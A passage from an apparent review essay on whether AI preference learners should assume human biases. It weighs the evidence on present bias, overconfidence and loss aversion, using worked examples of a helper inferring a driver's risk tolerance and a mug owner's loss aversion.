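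*Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) shows that a perfectly consistent person could also order a healthy snack in advance and then switch to an unhealthy one. On 80% of days she prefers the unhealthy snack by 1 unit of utility. On the other 20% she feels gorged and prefers the healthy one by 5 units. A week ahead she can't tell which kind of day it will be, so she orders the healthy snack, which is better on average by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 units. When the day comes, she switches to the unhealthy snack four times out of five.

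They prove that this result does not depend on the particular numbers. With two options, a consistent person who learns something between the two choices could produce any rate of switching below 100%. The same holds for more options if they lie on a single scale and the person always has one favorite point on it, with options becoming less attractive on either side. Actual data almost never show switching at 100%. This innocent explanation differs from Sozou's because the uncertainty is about the person's own future tastes rather than the promise. It also covers changes of mind that an uncertain hazard cannot explain.

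Effort tasks have the same problem. Halevy reports that Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger found time inconsistency when people divided unpleasant work between dates, but not when they divided money. He objects that the participants made their early decisions about work in a laboratory and the later ones online, so the setting changed along with the date. The difference might also reflect how busy or tired people turned out to be. Strack and Taubinsky find the conditions for measuring present bias more plausible in some later experiments with work, including one by Augenblick and Rabin (2019). In those experiments, the analyst can express the value of work in delayed payments at both dates, and can reasonably assume that a tiring week does not change how much the person values the money.

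Repeated observations give another reason to be careful with individual estimates. If revisions came from a stable trait, the same person should revise in much the same way each time. In recent data, however, stable differences between people explained only a small part of the variation. Much of what a learner recorded as someone's personal k would therefore reflect the week in which it observed her rather than a lasting trait.

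Demand for commitment is much harder to explain by uncertainty alone. A commitment contract removes an option in advance or attaches a penalty to it. Someone who only doubts a promise, or does not know how hungry she will be, has no reason to sign one. She expects to change her plan only for a good reason, and wants to stay free to do so. Strack and Taubinsky accept that taking up such a contract rules out time-consistent expected utility. Some people do take them up. Halevy lists a study by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan in which 35% chose a pay scheme with a built-in commitment, and one by Giné, Karlan and Zinman in which 11% of smokers opened a savings account designed to help them quit.

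An uncertain hazard cannot explain these findings, which justifies keeping present bias among a learner's hypotheses. The findings don't show how strong the bias is or how many people have it. Strack and Taubinsky warn that take-up can overstate or understate the number of people who are time inconsistent. A naive agent like Alice expects to walk past the donut store, so she would see no point in paying someone to keep her out. The 89% of smokers who turned down the account probably include some who had no present bias and others who had it but didn't know.

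## Overconfidence: a faulty mind or a small sample

A designer who builds in overconfidence changes what the learner assumes people believe. Alice could know every fact about the lunch options and still stop for a donut, because her bias lay in how she weighed rewards. An overconfident person misjudges the odds, so if she takes a risk that looks foolish, the learner can infer that she underestimated the danger, though she may mind it as much as anyone.

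But people can misjudge the odds without reasoning badly. Someone who has driven a road five times knows less about it than the highway authority does, and her estimate may be well off even if she reasons correctly from those trips. Psychologists have collected a great deal of evidence of overconfidence, and some of it comes from people who, like her, have only a small sample.

### Three meanings of one word

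Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, sort research on overconfidence into three kinds. Overestimation means thinking you did better than you did, like a student who believes she got five answers right when she got three. Overplacement means thinking you rank higher than you do compared with others. Overprecision means being too sure that you know the answer. For example, people who give a range for the length of the Nile and say they are 90% certain of it are right less than half the time. By Moore and Healy's count, about 64% of empirical studies examined overestimation, 5% overplacement and 31% overprecision.

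The same person can be overconfident in one of these three ways and underconfident in another. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* (Prims and Moore, 2017) describes a hypothetical student who is sure that she scored below 60% on an exam and came last, when she actually scored 75% and was about average. She underestimated her score and her rank, but she was also overprecise, because she was too sure of both estimates.

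Many experiments can't separate the first kind of overconfidence, overrating one's performance, from the third, overrating the quality of one's knowledge. For example, an experimenter asks participants whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then how likely they are to be right. If participants say 90% and are right 70% of the time, they have overrated both, and a single number measures both.

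*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) simulates an overconfident agent moving around a grid. Some squares carry rewards and others penalties, and any move may fail and send the agent sideways. The agent overestimates the probability of the most likely next square but otherwise plans correctly. If a move succeeds 80% of the time, for instance, the agent might plan as if it succeeded 95% of the time. It therefore takes the shortest path to the reward, right beside a large area of penalties. An underconfident agent underestimates the same probability and makes a long detour around penalties it would probably never have hit.

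This definition is closest to overprecision, because the agent's forecast is too narrow. When success is the most likely result, it also produces overestimation. But on a task that usually fails, the most likely next state is failure, and the same rule makes the agent too pessimistic. The definition doesn't involve rank, since the agent is alone on the grid.

In developing the rule, Shah and colleagues started from people's tendency to overrate the probability of events that are recent or easy to recall, not from research on overconfidence. They found that this tendency depended too much on context to put in a grid, so they used a simplified model instead. That is reasonable for a simulation, but a designer who wanted to apply the rule to real drivers would need evidence that drivers underestimate the chance of a skid, which the most famous finding about overconfident drivers does not provide.

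### Can most drivers be better than average?

In a study by Svenson (1981), 77% of Swedish participants rated themselves safer drivers than the median. *Overconfidence?* (Benoît and Dubra, 2007) shows that this result does not prove that many of them were wrong, even though only half of any group can be above its median.

Their argument works with a simplified version of their example. Half of drivers are good and never crash. The other half are bad and crash in their first year with probability 0.5. Nobody knows at the start which kind she is. After a year, all the good drivers and half the bad ones have a clean record, which makes 75% of the total. By Bayes' rule, each of them should conclude that

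P(good | no crash) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3

So three quarters of drivers correctly conclude that they are probably in the better half, and the remaining quarter know that they are bad. The average probability of being good is 0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 0 = 1/2, which is the true share of good drivers. The apparent contradiction comes from counting how many people say "above average" without asking how sure they are.

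There is a limit to how much this can excuse. If a fraction x of people each give a probability of at least q to being in the top fraction y, then in a rational population

q·x ≤ y

because the probabilities have to average out to y. By this rule, Svenson's 77% could each be up to 65% sure of being in the safer half. His American participants are harder to defend, since 82.5% of them placed themselves in the top 30% for skill. If each meant that this was at least 50% likely, the most that a rational population could produce is 0.3/0.5 = 60%.

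People who rate themselves against the average may mean different things by it. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, give the example of a man who sees a 45% chance that his IQ is 80, a 45% chance that it is 110, and a 10% chance that it is 115. He is probably above the median of 100, but his expected IQ is 97, so he could truthfully rate himself either above or below average.

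### Easy quizzes and hard quizzes

People also tend to rate themselves below the median at juggling and riding a unicycle, which a general habit of self-flattery would not predict. Moore and Healy explain both patterns by supposing that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well.

Suppose everyone expects to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it is easy and everyone scores 9. One participant has a gut feeling that she scored about 9. She knows that gut feelings can be wrong, so she moves only three quarters of the way from 5 to 9 and estimates her score at 8. Her good result might be due to an easy quiz or to her own skill and luck, so she moves only halfway for other people and estimates their scores at 7. She has underestimated her own score by one point and placed herself one point above people who did equally well. On a hard quiz where everyone scores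 1, the same reasoning gives 2 for herself and 3 for the others, so she overestimates her score and underestimates her rank. Three quarters and one half are the correct Bayesian weights if, for example, quiz difficulty has a variance of 4 while individual skill and the error in gut feelings each have a variance of 2.

Moore and Healy tested this on 82 participants, who each took 18 trivia quizzes and estimated both their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. Before the quizzes, they expected the same score for both, 5.36 on average. The table shows their estimates after each quiz but before they saw the answers. The last row corrects for the actual difference between the two scores.

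| | Easy quizzes | Medium quizzes | Hard quizzes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 10 | 8.86 | 5.92 | 0.71 |
| Average estimate of own score | 8.64 | 5.93 | 1.50 |
| Overestimation | −0.22 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Overplacement | 0.48 | 0.04 | −1.36 |

Moore and Healy don't believe that people are perfect Bayesians, and their explanation only requires that estimates fall between what people expected and what they experienced. It predicts that practice will not help much. Participants' estimates of their own scores did not steadily improve over the 18 rounds, even though the participants received full results after each one.

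Prims and Moore found the same reversal without changing the task. Participants guessed people's weights from photographs. One group earned a point for each guess within 40 pounds of the truth, and the other for each guess within 3 pounds. Participants with the 40-pound margin underestimated their scores by an average of 1.9 points out of 10 and overplaced themselves. Those with the 3-pound margin overestimated their scores by an average of 1.3 points and underplaced themselves.

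A learner with a single number for overconfidence can't represent this. If it fits the number to hard tasks, it will correct people in the wrong direction on easy ones. Shah and colleagues' motivating example is a graduate student who allows a month for a two-week paper and still misses the deadline. Assuming that people underestimate how long tasks take would help a learner interpret his behavior, but Moore and Healy cite studies in which people overestimate the time needed for short tasks. Giving each person a separate number doesn't solve the problem either. Li (2024) compared people's confidence in forecasting baseball, solving visual puzzles and guessing weights, and found that neither overestimation nor overplacement was stable across tasks.

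### Betting on one's own rank

Benoît and Dubra argued that surveys asking people to rank themselves against others could not show overconfidence, but they never claimed that people are free of it. They later ran two experiments with Moore that could show overconfidence if it existed.

In the first experiment, 129 people chose between betting $10 on their rank in a quiz and betting it on a chip drawn from a bag. When the chip had a 50% chance of winning, 74% preferred to bet that they would finish in the top half, which is within the rational limit. When the chance rose to 60%, 22% of these people switched to the bag, so those who switched had not been very sure of themselves. About 52% preferred betting on a top 30% finish to a 50% draw, which is also below the rational limit of 60% for that choice.

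The evidence of overconfidence came from the participants' results. People who choose a bet over a 50% draw should win it at least half the time, but only 32.8% of those who bet on finishing in the top 30% did so. A rational population would do this badly less than 1% of the time. In the second experiment, 74 students stated the probability that they would finish in the top half. Their average answer was 67.2%, when it should have been 50%, or at most 52% because of rounding.

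Both quizzes were easy, and if a quiz surprises everyone by being easy, they can all reasonably overrate their rank on it, like the participant who scored 9. The theorems behind the tests exclude this explanation by assuming that people know what kind of quiz they face. But half of the participants in the first experiment had seen a chart of other people's scores on the same quiz before betting, and it made no difference to their choices, so not knowing what kind of quiz they faced probably isn't the main explanation.

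Students might overstate their chances because they like betting on themselves. Benoît and colleagues calculate that a student in the second experiment who overstated her chances by 30 percentage points lost less than 54 cents on average, a small price for feeling or looking confident. They also count two earlier experiments with sound tests that found no overplacement, including Moore and Healy's, and two later ones that found it. Some overplacement on easy tasks is probably real, but the survey percentages don't show how much.

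### Are the unskilled unaware?

A learner could try to correct for overconfidence only in the people who need it. The obvious candidates are the least competent, since Kruger and Dunning reported in 1999 that the worst performers overrate themselves by far the most. They argued that people who lack a skill also lack the means to notice this.

McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, attribute the pattern to regression to the mean. The 25 shortest people in a group of 100 will not all be among the 25 lightest, so on average they rank higher for weight than for height. In the same way, people with the lowest test scores will on average rank higher in their own estimates than on the test, simply because the two are imperfectly related. If everybody also rates themselves a little too high, the best performers will look well calibrated. *Estimating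 the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence* makes the related point that measurement error in the test can produce the pattern even if skill and overconfidence are unrelated.

McIntosh and Della Sala describe two tests of this explanation. Burson and colleagues made a quiz harder by requiring very precise answers, which made people pessimistic. The worst performers then judged themselves fairly accurately, and the best greatly underrated themselves. In McIntosh and Della Sala's own experiment, people pointed at dots flashed on a touchscreen. The researchers then gave inaccurate people larger dots and accurate people smaller ones, so that everyone hit about half. The inaccurate people no longer overrated themselves more than the others did. They were still worse at telling which of their attempts had succeeded, so Kruger and Dunning were right, at least on this task, that skill and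 self-knowledge go together. But this difference in self-knowledge did not cause the famous pattern of poor performers overrating themselves the most.

Benoît and colleagues nonetheless read their second experiment as support for Kruger and Dunning. Students who got all five questions right on a practice quiz gave themselves a 71% chance of finishing in the top half, and 71% of them did. Those who got three or four right gave themselves 68% and 69%, but only 36% and 41% succeeded. The experiment avoids one of the usual objections, because the practice quiz sorted the students and a separate quiz tested their predictions. But all three groups guessed about 70%, which happened to be correct for the best students. A learner that treated the weaker students as unusually blind to their own ability would be explaining a difference in results with a difference in confidence that isn't there.

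### A range built from four memories

*Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) introduced the idea that overprecision also comes from limited experience, and *The naïve intuitive statistician* (2007), by the same three researchers, developed it further. Suppose somebody asks you for a range certain to contain the population of Burma. You recall a few Asian countries whose populations you know and use the lowest and highest figures as the ends of your range.

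With four countries, the range will be right about 60% of the time. If Burma is a random draw from the same group, it is equally likely to take any of the five places when all five countries are ranked by population. It falls outside the range if it comes first or last, which has a probability of 2/5. With n remembered values, the chance of falling inside is

(n − 1)/(n + 1)

This gives 50% for three values, and Hansson and colleagues found the same when they simulated the process with a United Nations list of 188 countries. It takes 19 values to reach 90%. So a person can remember and report everything accurately and still appear very overconfident.

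The model predicts that most of the overconfidence should disappear when people judge the probability of a given range instead of producing one. Suppose you have to judge how likely it is that Burma has between 25 and 60 million people. You can count how many of the countries you remember fall in that range, and one out of four gives 25%. A proportion from a small sample is imprecise, but on average it is about right. Hansson and colleagues had 20 people produce ranges and another 20 judge the probability of those same ranges. The second group was significantly less overconfident, but its probability judgments still exceeded the truth by about 10 percentage points, where the model predicts almost no error. When members of the second group then produced their own ranges, they became as overconfident as the first group.

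Hansson and colleagues see "no explicit information processing bias, only limited knowledge" in the person with four memories, but they also call her naïve. The second description seems fairer, because nothing stops her from realizing that the four countries she happens to remember probably don't include the largest and the smallest in Asia. A statistician with the same four numbers would give a wider range. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2024) reach a similar view after four experiments in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, concluding that people know their knowledge is incomplete but don't know how to allow for it.

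This counterpart is therefore weaker than the one for rank. Premise 2 does not strictly hold, because a fully reasonable person would not give the naïve person's range, whereas the driver with a clean record made no error. The cause of the error still matters to a helper, because more examples would correct it and a different question would mostly avoid it. Choosing a route also seems more like judging the probability of a given event than like producing a range, so the most dramatic figures for overprecision may have little bearing on how people drive.

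The post *The case for overconfidence is overstated* points out another weakness in those figures, which is that it is hard to reward people for honest ranges. If you pay them for having nine out of ten ranges contain the truth, their best strategy is to give nine ranges from zero to infinity and one absurdly narrow one.

Moore and Healy's experiment avoids this problem. Participants gave a probability for every possible score from 0 to 10, under a payment rule that rewarded honest answers. The ranges closest to 90% confidence had an average stated probability of 90.5% but contained the true score 73.1% of the time. That rate was only 55.1% before people had seen the quiz, when they knew least, and 85.6% after they had taken it, which was still significantly too low. Unlike the other two kinds of overconfidence, overprecision appeared on easy, medium and hard quizzes alike, and Moore and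 Healy say their theory cannot explain it.

The way confidence is measured may add to the overprecision that studies find. Hu and Simmons (2019), in *Do Belief Distributions Reduce Overconfidence?*, found that filling in a full set of probabilities usually made people more confident in their predictions, contrary to what they had expected. Overprecision also isn't universal. In *Wide of the Mark*, people who were asked about chance events with known odds spread their probabilities too widely. That fits Soll and colleagues' account, in which overprecision arises when people have to allow for what they don't know. Still, a designer who wants to build in one kind of overconfidence has the best case for overprecision.

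### A hazard that has not struck yet

Skids are rare, and the probability of a rare event is hard to learn from a few trials. If a car has a 10% chance of skidding into the ditch on each trip down a road, the chance of five safe trips in a row is 0.9^5, or 59%, so most people who drive the road five times will never skid.

The right conclusion depends on what the drivers already knew about roads. Suppose half of such roads are perfectly safe and the other half have the 10% hazard. After five safe trips, the probability that a road is dangerous is 0.59/(1 + 0.59) = 37%, and the expected hazard is 3.7% per trip. On a dangerous road, 59% of drivers will therefore underestimate the hazard by almost two thirds, even though their reasoning is sound. Drivers on safe roads offset this error by overestimating a hazard that is zero. A learner trained on accident black spots would have data only from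 the dangerous roads, so it would consistently infer overconfidence.

The selection gets worse if people stop using a road after a bad experience there. The only drivers left will be those who haven't had one, and anyone who could have told the learner that local drivers know about the ditch will have switched to another route.

Real people are not perfectly Bayesian about such records, but their errors don't all run toward overconfidence. Morais and Hertwig, in *Experimental Methods Are Not Neutral Tools*, describe experiments from the 1960s in which people watched poker chips come out of a bag one by one and judged which of two bags it was. They came close to Bayes' rule but gave too much weight to what they knew at the start. A driver who did the same would be too slow to trust a road after several safe trips. Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*,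 found that people who learn from samples also respond to how much confidence the sample statistically justifies.

More experience doesn't necessarily remove the errors. *Rationally Misplaced Confidence* (Lemoine, 2018) shows that when ability makes effort more productive, rational learners can remain wrong, on average, about their own ability. They end up overconfident if working harder makes results sufficiently more variable, and underconfident if it makes results less variable or leaves the variability unchanged.

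Moore and Healy cite surveys in which smokers overestimated their chance of getting lung cancer but believed they were at less risk than other smokers. Similarly, a driver may think she is safer than most and still overestimate her chance of crashing. If a learner treated her belief that she is safer than most as a sign of overconfidence, and so raised her estimate of the risk, it would make that estimate less accurate.

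### The icy short road

A driver has two ways to work in winter. The short road saves 20 minutes but is icy, and the learner's accident data put the chance of sliding into the ditch at 10% per trip. She takes the short road every day. The learner has to estimate how much she minds the ditch, measured as C, the number of minutes she would spend to avoid one slide. Suppose the true value of C is 500.

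A learner without a bias model assumes that she also believes the chance of leaving the road is 10%. Her choice then implies that 0.10 × C is less than 20, so C must be below 200. This rules out the true value, and the learner might later send her down other dangerous roads because it has inferred that she doesn't mind the danger. A learner with overconfidence built in has a real advantage here. It assumes that she believes the chance is only 2%, so it concludes only that C is below 1,000, a range that includes the true value.

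Suppose the second learner then infers from her other choices that C is 500. Its helper calculates that the expected loss from slides on the short road is 0.10 × 500 = 50 minutes per trip, more than the 20 minutes the road saves, so it sends her the long way. If the 10% figure is right, she gains 30 minutes per trip on average.

But she may know something that the accident data don't show, for example that a truck salts the road before she leaves home. If the hazard at that hour really is 2%, the short road adds only 10 minutes of expected delay from slides, and the helper wastes 10 minutes of her time every morning. The learner has her values right and predicts her route correctly, but it mistakes her knowledge for a bias. This could not happen in Shah and colleagues' grid, because the experimenters set the true odds and made the agent get them wrong. On a real road, somebody has to establish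 who has the better estimate. A wrong model of a person's beliefs can also distort the inferred values, but how much is a separate question.

Her safe trips are evidence about the hazard, if the learner can use them. Suppose it starts with equal odds on a hazard of 10% and one of 2%. The expected hazard is 6%, and the long road is better whenever it exceeds 20/500 = 4%, so the helper should intervene at first. After five safe trips the expected hazard is still 5.2%. After thirteen it drops just below 4%, and the helper should leave her alone. A driver with five safe trips and one with a whole winter of them take the same road with the same confidence, but only the first needs help. A learner that assumes fixed values for both the hazard and the bias will treat them identically. Once the helper has moved a driver to the long road, it gets no more evidence from her trips on the short one.

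Changes in the driver's behavior could also distinguish the two readings. A driver who relies on the salt truck will take the long road on mornings when it doesn't come, while an overconfident one may take her usual route. The learner can detect this difference only if it has information about the truck. Otherwise it will probably treat those mornings as noise.

The helper could also tell her the accident figure. A driver misled by a few lucky trips would have good reason to change her route, and one who knew about the salt would have good reason not to. An overprecise driver might ignore the figure too, so if she stays on the short road, the helper should ask her why.

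## Loss aversion: a distorted value or an effect of the question

A loss-averse person can know the odds exactly and still turn down a good bet, because losing $100 matters more to her than winning $100. This isn't obviously a mistake. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, who ran the best-known experiments with coffee mugs, concluded in 1990 that loss aversion is one of the "fundamental characteristics of preferences" and that training would probably not remove it. A designer who subtracts loss aversion as a bias therefore disagrees with the researchers who made it famous. Other economists think much of the evidence for loss aversion comes from how experimenters ask their questions. If they are right, a learner may be correcting for loss aversion that the person doesn't have.

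### The value function

Loss aversion is part of prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky proposed in 1979 as a description of how people choose between risky options. Its value function is

v(x) = x^α for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^η for losses (x < 0)

Here x is a change from a reference point, which is often what the person already has. The exponents α and η are usually below 1, so each further dollar matters a little less. A loss factor λ above 1 makes losses count for more than gains. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated λ at 2.25 and both exponents at 0.88. With these numbers, a gain of $100 counts as 57.5 and a loss of $100 as −129.5, so a person who might lose $100 on a coin toss would want a chance to win about $251. The full theory also replaces probabilities with weights that exaggerate small chances and understate large ones.

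The same function can explain why people are reluctant to part with things. Giving up a mug is a loss for someone who owns it, while getting one is a gain for someone who doesn't. Knetsch (1989) gave 76 people a mug and offered to swap it for a candy bar, and 89% kept the mug. He gave another 87 people the candy bar first, and 90% of them kept that. Economists call this the endowment effect, and they also use the term when people demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it, as they usually do.

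### Robots that expect caution

*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the value function into a preference learner for robots that move among pedestrians. Simulated users compared pairs of robot actions, each with many possible outcomes, including a rare collision. One learner assumed that users weigh each outcome by its probability. The other estimated λ, the exponents and the probability weights along with the reward function. When the simulated users had a λ of 2.25 or 3, the second learner chose much better actions. When they had no such distortions, the first learner did better, because the second needed extra data to estimate the unnecessary parameters. The experiment shows that the value function helps if users are loss averse, but it didn't test whether real people are.

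Other learners of this kind differ in what they count as a loss. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, apply the function to the difference between what happened and what the person expected, so a disappointing gain counts as a loss. They tested this on simulated ride-sharing passengers facing price changes. A similar model by Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, fitted people's choices in an investment game significantly better than the standard model. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017) does not use prospect theory and allows any attitude from risk neutrality to worst-case planning. Its model predicted drivers' behavior better than one based on expected value, especially when their own car was in danger, and the drivers' attitudes to risk varied widely.

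Better predictions don't show that the cautious choices were mistakes. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020), people and a robot arm stacked cups together. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 on average. In the laboratory, participants built the stable tower in 75% of trials. Kwon and colleagues call this choice "suboptimal", although it gives up only one point on average and avoids an 80% chance of getting nothing.

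Their robot used the model only to anticipate which cups its partner would reach for, and the ten participants finished faster with it than with a robot that expected them to choose the option with the higher average payoff. Anticipating cautious choices is appropriate whether the caution is a bias or a preference, but correcting them by building the unstable tower would have required determining which it was.

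The cup task also shows the risk of hard-coding the textbook parameters. Neither tower could lose points, so λ has no effect. With Tversky and Kahneman's other estimates, the 20% chance gets a weight of 26%, and the unstable tower is valued at 15.7, above the other tower's 14.0. A robot with these numbers built in would usually have reached for the wrong cup. Kwon and colleagues avoided this by fitting the parameters to people's choices.

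### Selling the mug for $5

Suppose that mug owners ask $7 on average and similar people without a mug offer $3. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, show how the standard theory derives both prices from λ. Let G be what the mug is worth in dollars when it counts as a gain. The owner feels its loss as λG, so she asks for that much. The buyer feels the money he hands over as a loss, so he pays only G/λ. In the simplest version, where every dollar counts equally,

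λG = 7 and G/λ = 3

which gives G = √21 = $4.58 and λ = √(7/3) = 1.53. If somebody offers $5 for the mug, a helper that subtracts loss aversion will sell it.

Whether the owner should thank the helper depends on why she asked for $7. The table gives five possible reasons, with example amounts for the third and fourth.

| Why she asks $7 | What the mug is worth to her | Result of selling at $5 |
|---|---|---|
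| Loss aversion that she would be glad to lose | $4.58 | Gains $0.42 |
| Loss aversion that is part of what she values | $7 | Loses $2 |
| A habit of opening $1 high when bargaining | $6 | Loses $1 |
| She misunderstood the procedure and asked $3 too much | $4 | Gains $1 |
| She likes this mug more than most people do | $7 | Loses $2 |

The bargaining habit makes sense at a flea market, where a high opening price may lead to a better deal. Laboratories often use the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure instead, in which the experimenter draws a price at random and the owner sells at that price if it is at least what she asked. Asking for more than the mug is worth to her can't raise the price, and may make her miss a sale she would have wanted. An owner who doesn't see this, and asks $7 for a mug worth $4 to her, will keep it when the random price is $6.

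In that case the helper's sale benefits her, but the helper has wrongly assigned her a λ of 1.53 and may use it to reinterpret her decisions about insurance or investments. It would do better to explain the procedure and ask her again.

### What happened after training

The economists Plott and Zeiler tried this in 2005. They trained participants in the pricing procedure and gave them paid practice with 14 lotteries, four of which paid a fixed sum. When the participants then named prices for mugs, the gap between sellers' and buyers' prices was gone.

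Isoni, Loomes and Sugden objected that in the practice lotteries, which the 2005 paper had not analyzed in detail, sellers still asked for significantly more than buyers offered, and the difference persisted. They worried that readers would think the training eliminated such gaps in general, so they ran their own version of the experiment with both lotteries and mugs, and found the lottery gap again.

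Plott and Zeiler (2010), in *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory*, replied that they had never claimed to remove every gap, but they conceded that two sentences of their abstract could mislead when read alone and supplied better wording. The lotteries were the practice, so participants had not practiced before them. Many participants had also named irrational prices, and sellers and buyers seemed to hold different beliefs about how the lotteries would turn out. Isoni and colleagues had treated this explanation as a conjecture after the fact. Plott and Zeiler also pointed out that Isoni and colleagues' mug data, like the original data, showed no gap.

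Both sides agree on the result for mugs, but its cause is less certain. Isoni and colleagues suggested, as one possibility, that people who had just won money in the lotteries were spending it freely, which would raise the buyers' offers even if there was no misunderstanding to clear up. Plott and Zeiler reply that the data cannot properly test this and that other experiments are evidence against it. Whichever explanation is right, the same session produced a λ near 1 for mugs and a higher one for lotteries, so a learner that gives each person a single λ would get one of them wrong.

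### Do reluctant sellers also avoid bets?

If a single λ explains both kinds of behavior, the people with the largest price gaps should also be the most reluctant to accept bets that could lose money. Chapman and colleagues tested this on 4,000 US adults in surveys with real payments. Each participant named a selling price and a buying price for the same lottery tickets, one of which had a 50% chance of paying about $10. Across tickets, the average selling price was 90% of the ticket's expected value and the average buying price was 68%, a clear endowment effect. But only 58% of participants asked more than they offered, while 12% named the same price twice and 30% asked less.

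The size of a person's gap barely predicted how they treated bets with possible losses. With the main measure of λ, the estimated relationship was −0.03, give or take 0.03. Of 150 combinations of subgroup and method, six showed a significant positive relationship and 20 a significant negative one. Selling and buying prices were also nearly unrelated, with a correlation of −0.11 after correcting for measurement error. The square root of 21 in the mug example therefore combines two numbers that may be largely unrelated.

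The way a question was set up predicted people's answers much better. Selling prices correlated with answers to other questions in which people had a bet and said how much money they would take instead. Buying prices correlated with answers to questions in which people had money and said how good a bet would have to be for them to take it instead. A learner that mixed the two kinds of question would probably misread some of the differences in answers as differences in taste.

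Dean and Ortoleva, however, found the predicted link among students at Brown University, and Gächter, Johnson and Herrmann found it in a German sample with a physical object instead of a lottery ticket. The results of a later study of a representative German sample agreed with those of Chapman and colleagues, whose own data showed hints of the link among the 5 to 10% of participants with the highest cognitive scores. That might explain why the link appeared at Brown, but a link found in that group is a weak basis for a learner meant for people outside it.

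One of the alternative theories that Chapman and colleagues discuss doesn't require loss aversion. Suppose an owner is unsure what the mug is worth to her, but thinks it is between $3 and $7. If she is cautious, she won't sell it for less than $7 and wouldn't have paid more than $3 for it, which are the same prices as in the example. A helper could do more for her by finding out how often she would use the mug than by estimating her λ.

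### The other bets on the list

Researchers often measure λ by showing people a list of coin tosses and seeing which ones they accept. In one list, every toss could win $100, and the possible losses were $10, $25, $50 and $100. Somebody who accepts the first two and rejects the others gets a λ of 2, which is the $100 win divided by the smallest rejected loss, $50. But she might have stopped accepting bets halfway down the list because the middle seemed reasonable. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, calculate that a person who answered this list at random would have an average λ of 3.47. Walasek and Stewart (2015) had already weakened and even reversed loss aversion by changing how symmetric the set of bets was.

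Zeif and Yechiam first used lists of bets from earlier research, in which the losses were mostly smaller than the gain. Only 22.8% of participants accepted a coin toss to win or lose $6. In the next study, the possible losses were spread evenly around $6, from $4 to $8, and 50.7% accepted the same toss. The average λ fell from 1.46 to 0.92. Changes in the order and wording of the questions may explain some of this drop, since listing the losses in increasing order had raised λ in the first study. All the bets were hypothetical.

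Loss aversion persisted at higher stakes. In Zeif and Yechiam's balanced lists, the average λ was 1.16 for losses of about $40 and 1.54 for losses of $100. So people seem to give larger losses more weight than equal gains, even when the design of the list doesn't bias them toward doing so.

The strongest evidence for loss aversion is a meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues, who found a mean λ of 1.96 across more than 150 laboratory and field studies. A smaller meta-analysis by Walasek, Mullett and Stewart put the mean at 1.31, with significant loss aversion in only six of 19 studies. Zeif and Yechiam attribute the difference to the choice of studies, tasks and versions of the model. Brown and colleagues cover far more of the literature, but lopsided lists are common in it, and averaging doesn't remove an error that the studies share. Mrkva and colleagues (2020) also found an average λ above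 1 in every one of their studies of risky choice, with a very large sample and losses as small as €2. Zeif and Yechiam got the same result with the same lists. So the finding is easy to replicate, but a designer can't treat the literature's 2.25 as a constant.

### When a loss could be the last one

When the stakes matter, people can have good reason to weigh losses more heavily than gains. A woman who can lose only $300 before she misses her rent should turn down some bets that would make her money on average, because she could lose her apartment after one bad result.

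Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, analyzes an agent that maximizes only its average long-run reward. In each round, the agent can take one unit for certain or a gamble with a 65% chance of winning 24 units and a 35% chance of losing 30. The gamble gains 5.1 units on average, so an agent that considered only the next round would always take it. But falling to zero ends the game with a large penalty. The best policy is therefore to take the certain unit until the agent has about 30 units, enough to survive a loss, and only then start to gamble.

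Chen also compares how much a loss reduces the agent's long-run prospects with how much a win improves them. When the agent is far from zero, the ratio settles at 2.23, although the loss is only 1.25 times the size of the win. How close this is to Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25 depends on the numbers in the example, but Chen proves that the ratio is above 1 whenever the gamble beats the certain gain on average and its loss is at least as large as its win. If the agent is shrinking whatever it does, it gambles when it is close to ruin, which resembles the risk-seeking that prospect theory attributes to people facing losses.

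Chen doesn't claim that this explains human behavior, and it can't explain much about $6 coin tosses, since nobody faces ruin over $6. For larger stakes, though, it does give an example of the reasonable person that premise 2 requires. A helper that saw only the gambles she refused would conclude that she overweights losses and might accept the next one on her behalf. Her bank balance would help distinguish the two explanations, because someone avoiding ruin should take more risk as her savings grow.

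### Loss aversion without losses

The possibility of ruin gives people a reason to be cautious about risk. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) looked for the same behavior where there was no risk. He described each lottery as 100 boxes of money, one of which he would open at random. He also offered a "mirror" of each lottery, which paid the average of all 100 boxes for certain.

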